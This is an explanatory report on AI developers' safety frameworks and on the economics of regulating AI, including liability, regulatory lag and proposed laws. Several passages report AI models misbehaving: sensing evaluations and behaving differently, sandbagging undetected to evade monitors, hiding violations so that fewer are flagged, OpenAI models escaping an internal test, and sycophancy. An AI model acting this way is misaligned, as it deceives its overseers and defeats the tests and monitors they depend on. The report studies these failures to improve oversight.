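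Anthropic once promised to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025 because dangerous abilities don't appear in neat groups, and said it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Its current plans are in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. One goal is to keep and analyze logs of all critical development work. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's safety policy raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

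At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development can continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors. If the company's case depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At Google DeepMind, internal safety councils have this role.

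Executives can decide quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes test results from "the past few days" and a conclusion reached the night before publication. But the same executives are responsible for the launch date, and a delay hurts their company.

### Acting before proof

When the evidence is unclear, a company can either wait for proof that a model is dangerous or tighten safeguards until someone shows that it isn't. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required the company to argue that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Anthropic first made major use of this standard in May 2025, and OpenAI soon made similar decisions.

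| Date | Model | What the company couldn't settle | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Whether the model would significantly help people make weapons | Applied its ASL-3 safeguards |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Whether it could help a novice cause severe biological harm | Treated it as High in biology |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Whether it could automate cyberattacks from start to finish | Treated it as High in cybersecurity |
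| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Whether it was Critical in cybersecurity | Paused work that didn't meet stricter controls |

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) combines better protection against theft of the model's weights with classifiers that block help with weapons. Anthropic applied it to Opus 4 without having established that the model needed it. The company could no longer rule out the danger as clearly as it had for earlier models, and a full study would have taken longer. It had already built the safeguards, and the classifiers targeted a narrow set of topics, so a false alarm would have inconvenienced ordinary users little. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve these protections.

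OpenAI had also prepared for its biology decision. In June 2025, a month before it released ChatGPT agent, it described how it was strengthening safeguards and expanding tests as its models approached the High threshold. With Astra, waiting for confirmation of the Critical rating would have delayed the response by another 25 days.

#### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's policy allows the company to declare its acceleration threshold met when it either observes or expects doubled progress. In early November 2026, the company warned in an amended prospectus for a share sale that it might imminently meet the threshold. Cotra replied that, on her reading of METR's evidence, it already had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic then filed a second amendment on November 10, saying it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and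 what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

This is an anticipatory trigger, but it came after months of evidence in that direction. In its review of the August risk report, METR found that the public version understated the acceleration by describing it as "less than double". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with the true figure more likely to be below that than above it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

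The public wording was consistent with that estimate. But Anthropic published only which side of the threshold it was on, which hid how close it was. Anyone preparing a response needs to know that distance. A reader of the August report would probably have expected more time than the company thought it had.

Earlier in the year, METR reviewed the February risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR warned that staff surveys are a poorly calibrated way to judge how much AI helps, and thought the company's argument overlooked how much research could speed up before AI automated it fully.

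It isn't obvious what the November declaration requires. Several of the policy's duties, including outside review of heavily redacted reports, apply only once a "highly capable" model crosses the threshold. Zinner notes that Anthropic, in documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 dated one day before the declaration, said it didn't think that model had crossed the threshold but was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the declaration concerns the direction of the company's research rather than a single model. A company could therefore meet the threshold for some time before any model triggers the duties attached to it.

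Anthropic later took the larger step of pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on November 30, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A release pause limits what the public can do with a new model, but it doesn't by itself slow the research that the acceleration threshold is about.

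### When the tests themselves fail

All these thresholds rely on tests that can make a model look safer than it is. One cause is weak elicitation, where testers fail to bring out a model's full ability. Anthropic's 2023 policy specified using 1% of training compute for elicitation. The 2024 version called for testers to match the effort they expected from real attackers, which is a better aim but harder to verify. Most of the improvements in tools or prompting that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute. If Anthropic's testers had missed one of that size, it could have used up nearly all of the old sixfold buffer without their knowing.

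Saturated tests, such as ExploitBench after Astra's perfect score, are another problem. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated, and that the company still rated that risk "low" but with less conviction than before. A saturated test should lead to stricter safeguards if a company has to rule out danger, but it can easily delay them if the company waits for proof of danger.

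A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that considers this possibility won't necessarily act on it. But suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests and 20% of real tasks, testers will measure a violation rate of 0.4%, but the rate in real tasks will be 8%.

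Ability tests have a similar weakness, because a model could stay below a capability threshold by deliberately scoring low, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. OpenAI has mostly seen such evasion when the model was told to do it, but still takes the trend seriously because Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

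#### Why fewer violations can be bad news

A reactive rule responds to the violations that people find:

violations found = violations committed × share detected

Suppose an old model commits 100 violations a month and monitors detect 60% of them, so staff see 60. A more capable model commits 200 but hides them better, so monitors detect only 15% and staff see 30. A rule based on the number of detected violations will loosen the safeguards even though the actual number has doubled.

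In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Part of that drop could come from reasoning that reveals less, but there is good evidence that much of the drop is real. Astra also made no attempt on the infrastructure in OpenAI's trap tests, where an attempt would have been visible regardless of its reasoning. Without a separate check like this, the lower count would be hard to interpret.

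Missing safeguards can also give false reassurance, because a classifier that isn't running raises no flags. The August commentary reports that Anthropic had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and that disclosure of the gap led to a less favorable risk rating for chemical and biological weapons. A policy therefore shouldn't allow any controls to be loosened because the number of flags has fallen until staff have remeasured the detection rate on the new model, for example with planted violations.

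### Objections and the companies' replies

Critics say the thresholds are too vague to bind anyone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version is clearer than its predecessor but commits the company to little, because it doesn't say how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Anthropic replies that fixed tests and lists of controls go out of date, may miss new dangers and may be stricter than the real risk requires. It therefore focuses on what a developer must be able to argue, and to whom. This seems right for individual tests, which saturate quickly, but less convincing for dates, margins and required levels of confidence. A company can revise those openly, and without them an outsider can hardly tell whether it has broken its own policy.

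The companies also judge themselves. Anthropic addresses this with outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and can publish their disagreements. It also commissions a yearly check of whether it followed its procedures. However, its policy requires outside review of the substance only when a report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted, or when the trust asks for a review. Anthropic mostly decides whether the first two conditions apply. METR's November work shows that such a review can find something the company's own report left out. According to the policy, it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

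Competition gives companies a reason to loosen their policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The February 2026 version no longer makes this promise unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development. The company now promises to delay as needed when it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or when all competitors at that level can show they have contained catastrophic risk.

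A jump would often give a company such a lead, so the promise covers an important case. But Anthropic must have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and it can rarely know what others haven't released. OpenAI has a similar escape clause. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its framework, OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The pauses of 2026 show that both companies will sometimes accept a delay despite the competition, though neither has yet had to accept a long one while falling behind.

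False alarms are the main objection from users. OpenAI expects Astra's monitoring to cause interruptions, which can affect long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Besides recalibrating, the company lets ChatGPT and Codex users review a paused action before continuing, but tasks that run through its developer interface stop. Precautionary safeguards can easily become permanent, because a company that already has them in place has little reason to pay for a study that would show they were unnecessary. Setting a date for that study when the safeguards are introduced would help prevent this.

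### A checklist for judging a policy

- Which dangerous abilities does the policy leave out, and who can act on one that isn't listed?
- How far below the dangerous level does the warning come? The company should be able to show that this covers growth between tests, its own response time and at least one jump.
- What triggers a test between the scheduled ones? Better tools and larger computing budgets should count, as well as new models.
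- Have the safeguards for the next level already passed their tests?
- If a test is inconclusive or saturated, do the safeguards tighten?
- How often does the company measure the share of violations its monitors detect, and does it do so again for each new model?
- Who can order a restriction the same day, and which outsiders see the unredacted evidence?
- What would allow the company to loosen a safeguard, and does it have to announce the change before making it?

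## Choosing when to regulate: the economics of regulatory lag

Companies can revise a safety policy in months, but governments usually need years to change a law. Economists first studied this delay in electricity pricing, where it has benefits as well as drawbacks.

### Lag in utility pricing

An electricity company with a local monopoly could charge far more than its costs, so a regulator often sets its prices. Under rate-of-return regulation, the regulator adds up the company's costs, allows a fair return on its capital and sets prices to cover both. Those prices stay the same until the next review, even if the company's costs change.

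Suppose a company's income just covers its costs, and right after a price review it finds a way to save $10 million a year. If the next review is three years away, the company keeps $30 million. If the regulator cut prices at once, the company would keep nothing and have little reason to look for savings.

This reward matters because rate-of-return regulation tends to encourage waste. Baumol and Klevorick's *Input Choices and Rate-of Return Regulation* (1970) reviewed the evidence that a regulated company will use more capital, relative to labor, than the cheapest method of production requires, because extra capital increases the profit the regulator allows. Paradoxically, the company wants more capital as the allowed return gets closer to the cost of capital.

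Bailey and Coleman (1971), in *The Effect of Lagged Regulation in an Averch-Johnson Model*, worked out when regulatory lag reduces a regulated company's waste. If the allowed return equals the cost of capital and the regulator adjusts prices continuously, the company breaks even whatever it does, so it has no incentive to produce efficiently. With lag, it chooses the cheapest method and produces more than an unregulated monopoly would. If the allowed return is higher than the cost of capital, a short lag may change nothing, and the waste starts to shrink only when the lag exceeds a certain length.

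When costs jump, the same lag hurts the company. A $10 million increase right after a review would cost the company in the example $30 million. Joskow (1974), in *Inflation and Environmental Concern*, argued that US regulators mostly left utilities alone as long as prices didn't rise in dollar terms. Falling costs made that easy for years, but then inflation brought a wave of requests for higher prices, and regulators adopted clauses that passed on fuel costs automatically. An article from the Cato Institute describes backlogs of cases so long that inflation had eroded much of each increase before it took effect. According to *Regulatory lag fallacy*, efficient utilities stood to lose the most because they had no waste left to cut.

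Regulators have since tried to keep the benefits of regulatory lag while avoiding its harms. In a more recent article, Joskow reports that US electricity distributors under performance-based regulation typically have three to five years between reviews. Many of these schemes let the regulator reopen the case early or let the company pass on extraordinary costs.

#### What carries over to safety

The basic trade-off in utility regulation also applies to AI, since a rule that stays fixed for some years lets developers plan and profit from finding cheaper ways to comply. But a long lag rewards a utility for cutting its costs, which usually saves real resources, while it also rewards an AI developer for cutting its safety work, which may just shift risk onto other people.

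A utility whose costs jump will ask for a review, because it loses money every day until its prices change. An AI developer may not ask for one when its model's abilities jump, because it can profit from the old rules until someone changes them, and the people at risk may not know that anything has happened. Delay is also harder to make up for with AI, since a later safety rule can't undo a cyberattack the way a later price increase can repay a utility's losses.

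Lag may also affect how much safety technology companies develop. Heyes (1995), in *Lagged Regulation of Energy Industries*, studied regulators who must tighten environmental standards as pollution controls improve but can choose when. He showed that they can use the delay to influence the supply of clean technology. If a regulator made every new AI safeguard compulsory as soon as one company had demonstrated it, companies might prefer not to demonstrate any.

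### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to most new technologies. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In the 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unpaved roads.

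The pacing problem, a term the legal scholar Gary Marchant helped popularize, is that technology changes faster than law. It's easy to confuse with the Collingridge dilemma, but the remedies differ. Passing laws overnight would solve the pacing problem, but legislators still wouldn't know in the early years what to put in them. Better forecasts would help with the Collingridge dilemma but wouldn't speed up legislation.

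A sudden jump in AI capability can make existing evidence out of date, and it shortens the time between the first sign of danger and widespread use.

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. The essay *Radical Optionality* takes a similar approach to AI, arguing that governments should now build the capacity to regulate because the stakes and the uncertainty are both high. Governments are unlikely to regret hiring staff who can evaluate models, since those staff will be useful whether the eventual rules are strict or loose.

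### Rules before harm and liability after it

A government can tell companies in advance what precautions to take, or it can make them pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that should decide the choice: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

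For AI, the first consideration mostly favors liability, since developers know far more about their models than regulators do. Liability also encourages companies to prevent harm, because they may have to pay for it afterward. If a company's new model turns out to be much more capable than expected, the company has a reason to strengthen its safeguards that same day, whereas a rule that lists required safeguards stays the same until someone amends it.

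However, this works only if the company notices the jump, and OpenAI underestimated the model that escaped in July 2026. Victims may also have trouble suing. Someone whose computer was hacked may never learn which model the attacker used, or whether the attack would have succeeded without it.

#### The company that can't pay

Limited ability to pay is probably the biggest problem with using liability to control catastrophic risks. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) pointed out that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that causes $100,000 of damage just like one that causes $30,000. A utility with assets of $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses and spend too little on its safety.

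The form of liability matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $30 million accident from 10% to 5%. The precaution reduces expected harm by $1.5 million, which is more than it costs, so the company should take it. The table shows what the company itself would save.

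| Company's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| $12 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| $8 million | $0.4 million | $0.8 million |

If the company has $12 million, it takes the precaution only under negligence, where proper care frees it from all liability. If it has $8 million, it doesn't take the precaution under either rule. Negligence therefore works better when companies can't pay, but it requires a court to decide what proper care would have been. That is difficult right after a capability jump, when there is no established standard for the new model.

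Insurance could fill the gap, but such companies have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses he would never have borne. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* that these requirements can exclude small companies whose activities would be worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to improve safety only if insurers can observe how careful a company is; otherwise, it weakens the company's incentive to be careful.

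AI insurers are in a poor position to do this because they have few past losses to learn from, and a jump in capability makes even those less relevant. Some major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

### Option value in both directions

An option is valuable because its owner can wait for information before deciding. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck illustrate this with a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one product a year forever. The product sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building today is worth $600 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $773. So the company should wait, even though building today would be profitable.

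A safety rule is like the factory if it is expensive to introduce and hard to repeal. Rules can be hard to repeal because companies redesign their products around them and officials build careers on enforcing them. A government that waits can still pass the rule next year, when it may know whether the danger is real.

But the same reasoning can favor restraint. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. If the authorities preserve it, they can still develop it later, but they can't restore it after building on it. Preserving it therefore has extra value, even to someone who is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry showed in the same year that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible actions too often.

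These arguments are compatible because both favor the choice that is easier to reverse. A regulator therefore has to ask whether the rule or the harm would be harder to undo, which depends on the case. For example, a government can lift a temporary limit on who may use a model, but nobody can recall published weights.

The prospect of learning more doesn't always justify extra caution today. In 2000, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich modeled people who consume something that may turn out to be harmful, with damage that builds up over time. If people expect to learn whether it is harmful, they can plan to cut back later, which makes consuming now less dangerous. Under a common assumption about attitudes to risk, learning justifies more caution now only if people are fairly tolerant of risk (relative risk aversion below 1). Many economists think relative risk aversion is higher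 than that. Irreversible harm is a separate reason for caution.

### A worked decision

Suppose that restricting a new kind of model now would cost 2, in some common unit such as billions of dollars. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. If the government waits and the model is dangerous, it will cause harm of 30 before a restriction takes effect, and society will then pay for the same restriction. Waiting has an expected cost of

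0.1 × (30 + 2) = 3.2

so the government should act now. Waiting avoids an unnecessary restriction in nine cases out of ten, which saves 1.8 on average, but the expected harm is 3.

If the harm builds up steadily, halving the regulatory lag reduces the harm to 15. The loss from waiting is then 0.1 × 17 = 1.7, which is less than 2, so a government that can regulate this quickly should wait.

With a restriction cost c, a probability of danger p and a harm H during the lag, acting now is better if

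p(H + c) > c, or H > c(1 − p)/p

With the numbers above, the two choices lead to the same loss when the harm is 18. If the original lag was a year, a harm of 18 corresponds to a lag of about seven months.

The result is sensitive to the probability of danger. With a harm of 30, the government should act if that probability is above 6.25%. Two officials who agreed on everything else but put it at 5% and 10% would disagree about whether to act, and forecasts of AI risk are rarely precise enough to settle the dispute.

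Testing may be better than either choice. Suppose a test costs 0.5, delays nothing important and detects a dangerous model 80% of the time. Ignoring false alarms, the expected cost is

0.5 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 32) = 1.3

This costs less than restricting now or waiting with either lag. The test remains better than restricting now unless it misses more than about 43% of dangerous models.

### Economic models of AI regulation

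#### Gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. They assume that each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster occurs, some industries that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the new technology is. People become more optimistic as time passes without a disaster, at a rate that doesn't depend on how widely they use the new technology.

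An industry should switch when its extra output today is greater than the expected loss from getting stuck:

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

Q_N and Q_O are the productivity of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and α is how well the new one suits the industry. μ is the chance that the new technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. δ measures the damage, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

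Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years for a disaster if one is coming, and a 50% chance of getting stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output, and the discount rate is 4%. The table applies their formula to these numbers, with the old technology growing at 2% a year.

| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of disaster | Industries that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Industries that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
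|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Faster growth eventually justifies slower adoption. The damage grows with the technology, and when growth is close to the discount rate, damage in the distant future counts for almost as much as damage today. Being stuck with the damage forever is as bad as about 71 years of today's damage if growth is 2.6%, and 500 years if growth is 3.8%. A short delay also gives up little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future.

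This result depends heavily on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate, and the discount rate is as much a matter of choice as of measurement. The result also holds only when the damage is large. If the damage is smaller than the industry's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

Companies will adopt a technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax equal to the rest of the expected damage would correct this, but it would have to differ between industries. The government could instead keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until it has proved reasonably safe. This is often easier because officials only need to know roughly which industries are most dangerous.

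#### Learning from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) questions whether waiting is enough to learn about a technology's harms. He thinks some harms appear only when many people use the technology. For example, laboratory tests might show how a student uses a chatbot, but not how schools and students will adapt over several years.

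In his model, a government chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, wider use in the first period makes the harm more likely to show. The following table uses a benefit of 1 and a possible damage of 4 per period at full adoption, with the second period counting for 90% as much as the first. The laboratory has a 50% chance of detecting harm. (The table is based on the model's payoffs because the January 2024 draft has a sign error in one of its formulas.)

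| How the government learns | Can it reverse adoption? | Best early adoption if the chance of harm is 20% | 28% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | Either | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 69% | 42% | 0% |
| From laboratory tests | Yes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| From laboratory tests | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A government should adopt AI fully even at a 35% chance of harm if use reveals the harm and the government can withdraw the technology. It expects a loss in the first period, but what it learns is worth more than that loss. If adoption is permanent and tests can find the harm, the government should hold back even at a 20% chance. So Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mostly about how people learn, which economic theory can't settle.

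Both kinds of learning occur with AI. Developers can test in a laboratory whether a model can exploit software flaws, but OpenAI recognized only after release that its GPT-4o update was too sycophantic. It seems reasonable for rules to require tests before release for hacking and weapons, and to rely more on monitored use for subtler social effects.

#### Testing, taxes and approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) adds disagreement between developers and society about the chance of harm. Suppose a release would earn a developer 1 and might cause harm of 30. Society puts the chance of harm at 10%, but the developer puts it at 2%. If the developer must pay for any harm, it expects to pay 0.6 and releases the model, although society expects harm of 3. So liability can fail even when the developer has enough money to pay.

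A tax charged in advance could use the regulator's estimate instead. But developers also decide how many people to test a model on, depending on how they expect the test to turn out. The regulator can't observe those expectations, and developers would misreport them to pay less tax. So a single tax rate would lead some developers to test on too many people and others on too few.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct limits solve this problem. The regulator first allows either a full release or a test with a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the AI system. In their model, this produces the best possible outcome, even if developers can't pay for all the harm they cause. They see Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview as the kind of test their theory predicts.

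The best size for the test depends on the ratio of the information's value to the expected harm to society from each additional user. With one plausible setting in their formula, halving this ratio cuts the best test to a quarter of its size and halves its chance of revealing anything. When a model is very dangerous, a test with real users therefore has to be small and may reveal little. Tests without real users, such as attacks on simulated networks, then become more important.

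Guerreiro and colleagues made a different recommendation in an earlier version of the paper. They found that neither compulsory testing nor regulatory approval was enough by itself, and that cheap compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. Both versions include testing but combine it with different measures, which is a good reason not to treat either combination as settled.

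Newer work relaxes other assumptions. According to the 2026 version's literature review, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) show that a regulator who doesn't know how a company learns should set a limit on users and adjust it as evidence comes in. Lian and Schaab (2026) add competition between countries, which affects how strictly each wants to regulate. Chen and Hua (2026) study how to design liability for catastrophic risks.

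### When harm is sudden

In the worked decision, waiting was the better choice after the government halved its lag, but only because the harm also halved. A shorter lag reduces only the harm that builds up over time. If the full harm of 30 arrives on the first day, waiting has an expected cost of 3.2 whatever the lag. If 20 of the 30 arrives at once, even an instant response leaves an expected cost of 0.1 × 22 = 2.2, so the government should act first. With these numbers, acting first is better than any reactive rule once the immediate harm exceeds 18.

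A larger sudden harm also weakens the case for learning from use. In the example based on Gans's model, if the damage is 4 and the government can reverse adoption, full early adoption is worthwhile up to a 39% chance of harm. If the damage is 30, the limit falls to about 6%. Withdrawing the technology protects people in the second period but doesn't prevent harm in the first.

A jump in capability, as opposed to harm, causes a different problem for Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. After 40 such years with 2.6% growth, 78% of industries should have switched to it. But suppose the technology then gains new abilities. The old record is evidence about a weaker technology, so people might have to put the chance of disaster back at 20%. In that case, only about 1% of industries should be using it, ignoring any gain in productivity.

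### When use doesn't reveal the danger

Waiting is useful only if someone notices the harm. During the shorter lag, a dangerous model causes harm of 15. If officials have only a 50% chance of noticing in each such period, they take two periods on average and the harm is 30. The loss from waiting is then 3.2 again, so poor monitoring cancels the whole benefit of a faster government.

Gans's argument for early adoption also fails if harm doesn't show, because adopting sooner then exposes more people without teaching anyone anything. The government is back in the first row of his table. Some AI dangers, such as break-ins that nobody notices, are probably like this. For these, laboratory tests designed to provoke a specific failure would be more useful than a long period of ordinary use.

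Testing followed by approval is also less reliable here. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a test either produces public information about the risk or leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged. A test that wrongly suggests a model is safe could be worse than no test, because it would make the regulator more willing to approve a full release.

### When early rules are hard to undo

Suppose that a government can't repeal an early restriction, and that a permanent one costs a further 3 if the model turns out to be safe. Acting now then costs

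2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7

while waiting still costs 3.2. The government should wait, even with the longer lag. An extra cost of about 1.3 would already be enough to make the two choices equal.

The three models largely leave out the possibility that regulators will hesitate to loosen restrictions. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the government can open an industry to the new technology at the right moment, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the regulator lifts its limits when the test results are good. Real regulators may wait longer, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but will hardly notice the benefits they delayed.

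Even the prospect of a rule can discourage invention. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% once an extension of product liability became possible. Some of the lost inventions might have made implants safer.

A rule that is hard to repeal is therefore a reason to wait, but AI may also be hard to withdraw once it is in use, which is a reason to act. If the harm is also permanent and rises to 60, waiting costs 0.1 × 62 = 6.2, so restricting is again the better choice at 4.7, even with the risk of a permanent mistake. If officials could lift the rule when the danger proved false, the cost of restricting would fall to 2, so making the rule easy to reverse may deserve more effort than estimating the danger more precisely.

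## Writing rules that can tighten and loosen in time

If officials can easily lift a rule that proves unnecessary, they can risk introducing it earlier. How well this works depends on what triggers the rule and how quickly it takes effect, and legal mechanisms differ widely in both.

| Device | What sets it off | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A developer discovers an incident | Hours to weeks for the report, longer for any response |
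| Testing or approval before release | A planned release | Before the public gets the model |
| Automatic trigger | A measurement crosses a fixed level | As soon as someone takes the measurement |
| Emergency power | An official's judgment, sometimes with a court's consent | Hours to weeks |
| Limit on the pace of capability growth | A model gains more than the permitted amount | During development, if developers test often enough |
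| Expiry date | The calendar | On the date, unless lawmakers extend the rule |
| Scheduled review | The calendar | Months to years |

### Incident reports

In July 2025, the European Union published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The Code's safety and security chapter gives developers of the most capable models two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

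California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours.

All these deadlines run only from when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic found its January break-in in August, so even the shortest deadline would have meant a delay of about seven months. California's list may also leave out a model that breaks into another company without hurting anyone, because most of the incidents on it involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. After a capability jump, such near misses could be the earliest evidence a government gets.

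SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

### Forecasts, tests and approval

The EU Code also requires developers to plan ahead. Each developer defines levels of risk and estimates when one of its models will first exceed the highest level they have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the developer has to explain its assumptions. It also chooses when to run quick tests during development, such as when training compute reaches a certain amount or more users get access. When it judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that allows for improvements after the test.

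These are most of the parts an anticipatory scheme needs. But the developer chooses the levels, test points and margin size, so a poor forecast can weaken all three.

The AI Act contains an automatic trigger. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it. Compute is useful as a trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts. It captures little of the effect of better algorithms or tools, but the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

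*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US federal bills, none of which had become law by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest on releases, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

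Requiring approval before release keeps a model from the public until someone has tested it, however far ahead of the trend it is. But a rule that applied only at release would not have covered the OpenAI models that escaped in July, because they were running in an internal test. A regulator would also need enough staff to keep up with releases, since Google DeepMind released four models in about five weeks this autumn.

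### Limits on growth and emergency powers

The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Unlike the other devices in the table, such a limit can make the jump smaller. In the earlier example, a company that tested every six months and took three months to respond needed a margin of 18.7 points. If it instead had to stop whenever a model gained 5 points over the last approved one, and wait until stronger safeguards were ready, a margin of 5 points plus measurement error would be enough, as long as it tested often enough to stop in time.

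That measurement error could be the larger part, since the uncertainty in a single score can reach eight points. A limit on a general index could also miss a jump in one dangerous skill. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, during which capability would grow by 21 points at the usual rate.

The draft also includes emergency powers, which Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm. It would also require developers to maintain the ability to slow down or shut off their models. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce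 bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) notes that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed its July breach. Lawmakers can propose a rule quickly after an incident, but the remaining steps in making it law take longer.

Anthropic has suggested a much narrower power in a draft bill that Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The government would also have to prove its case in court.

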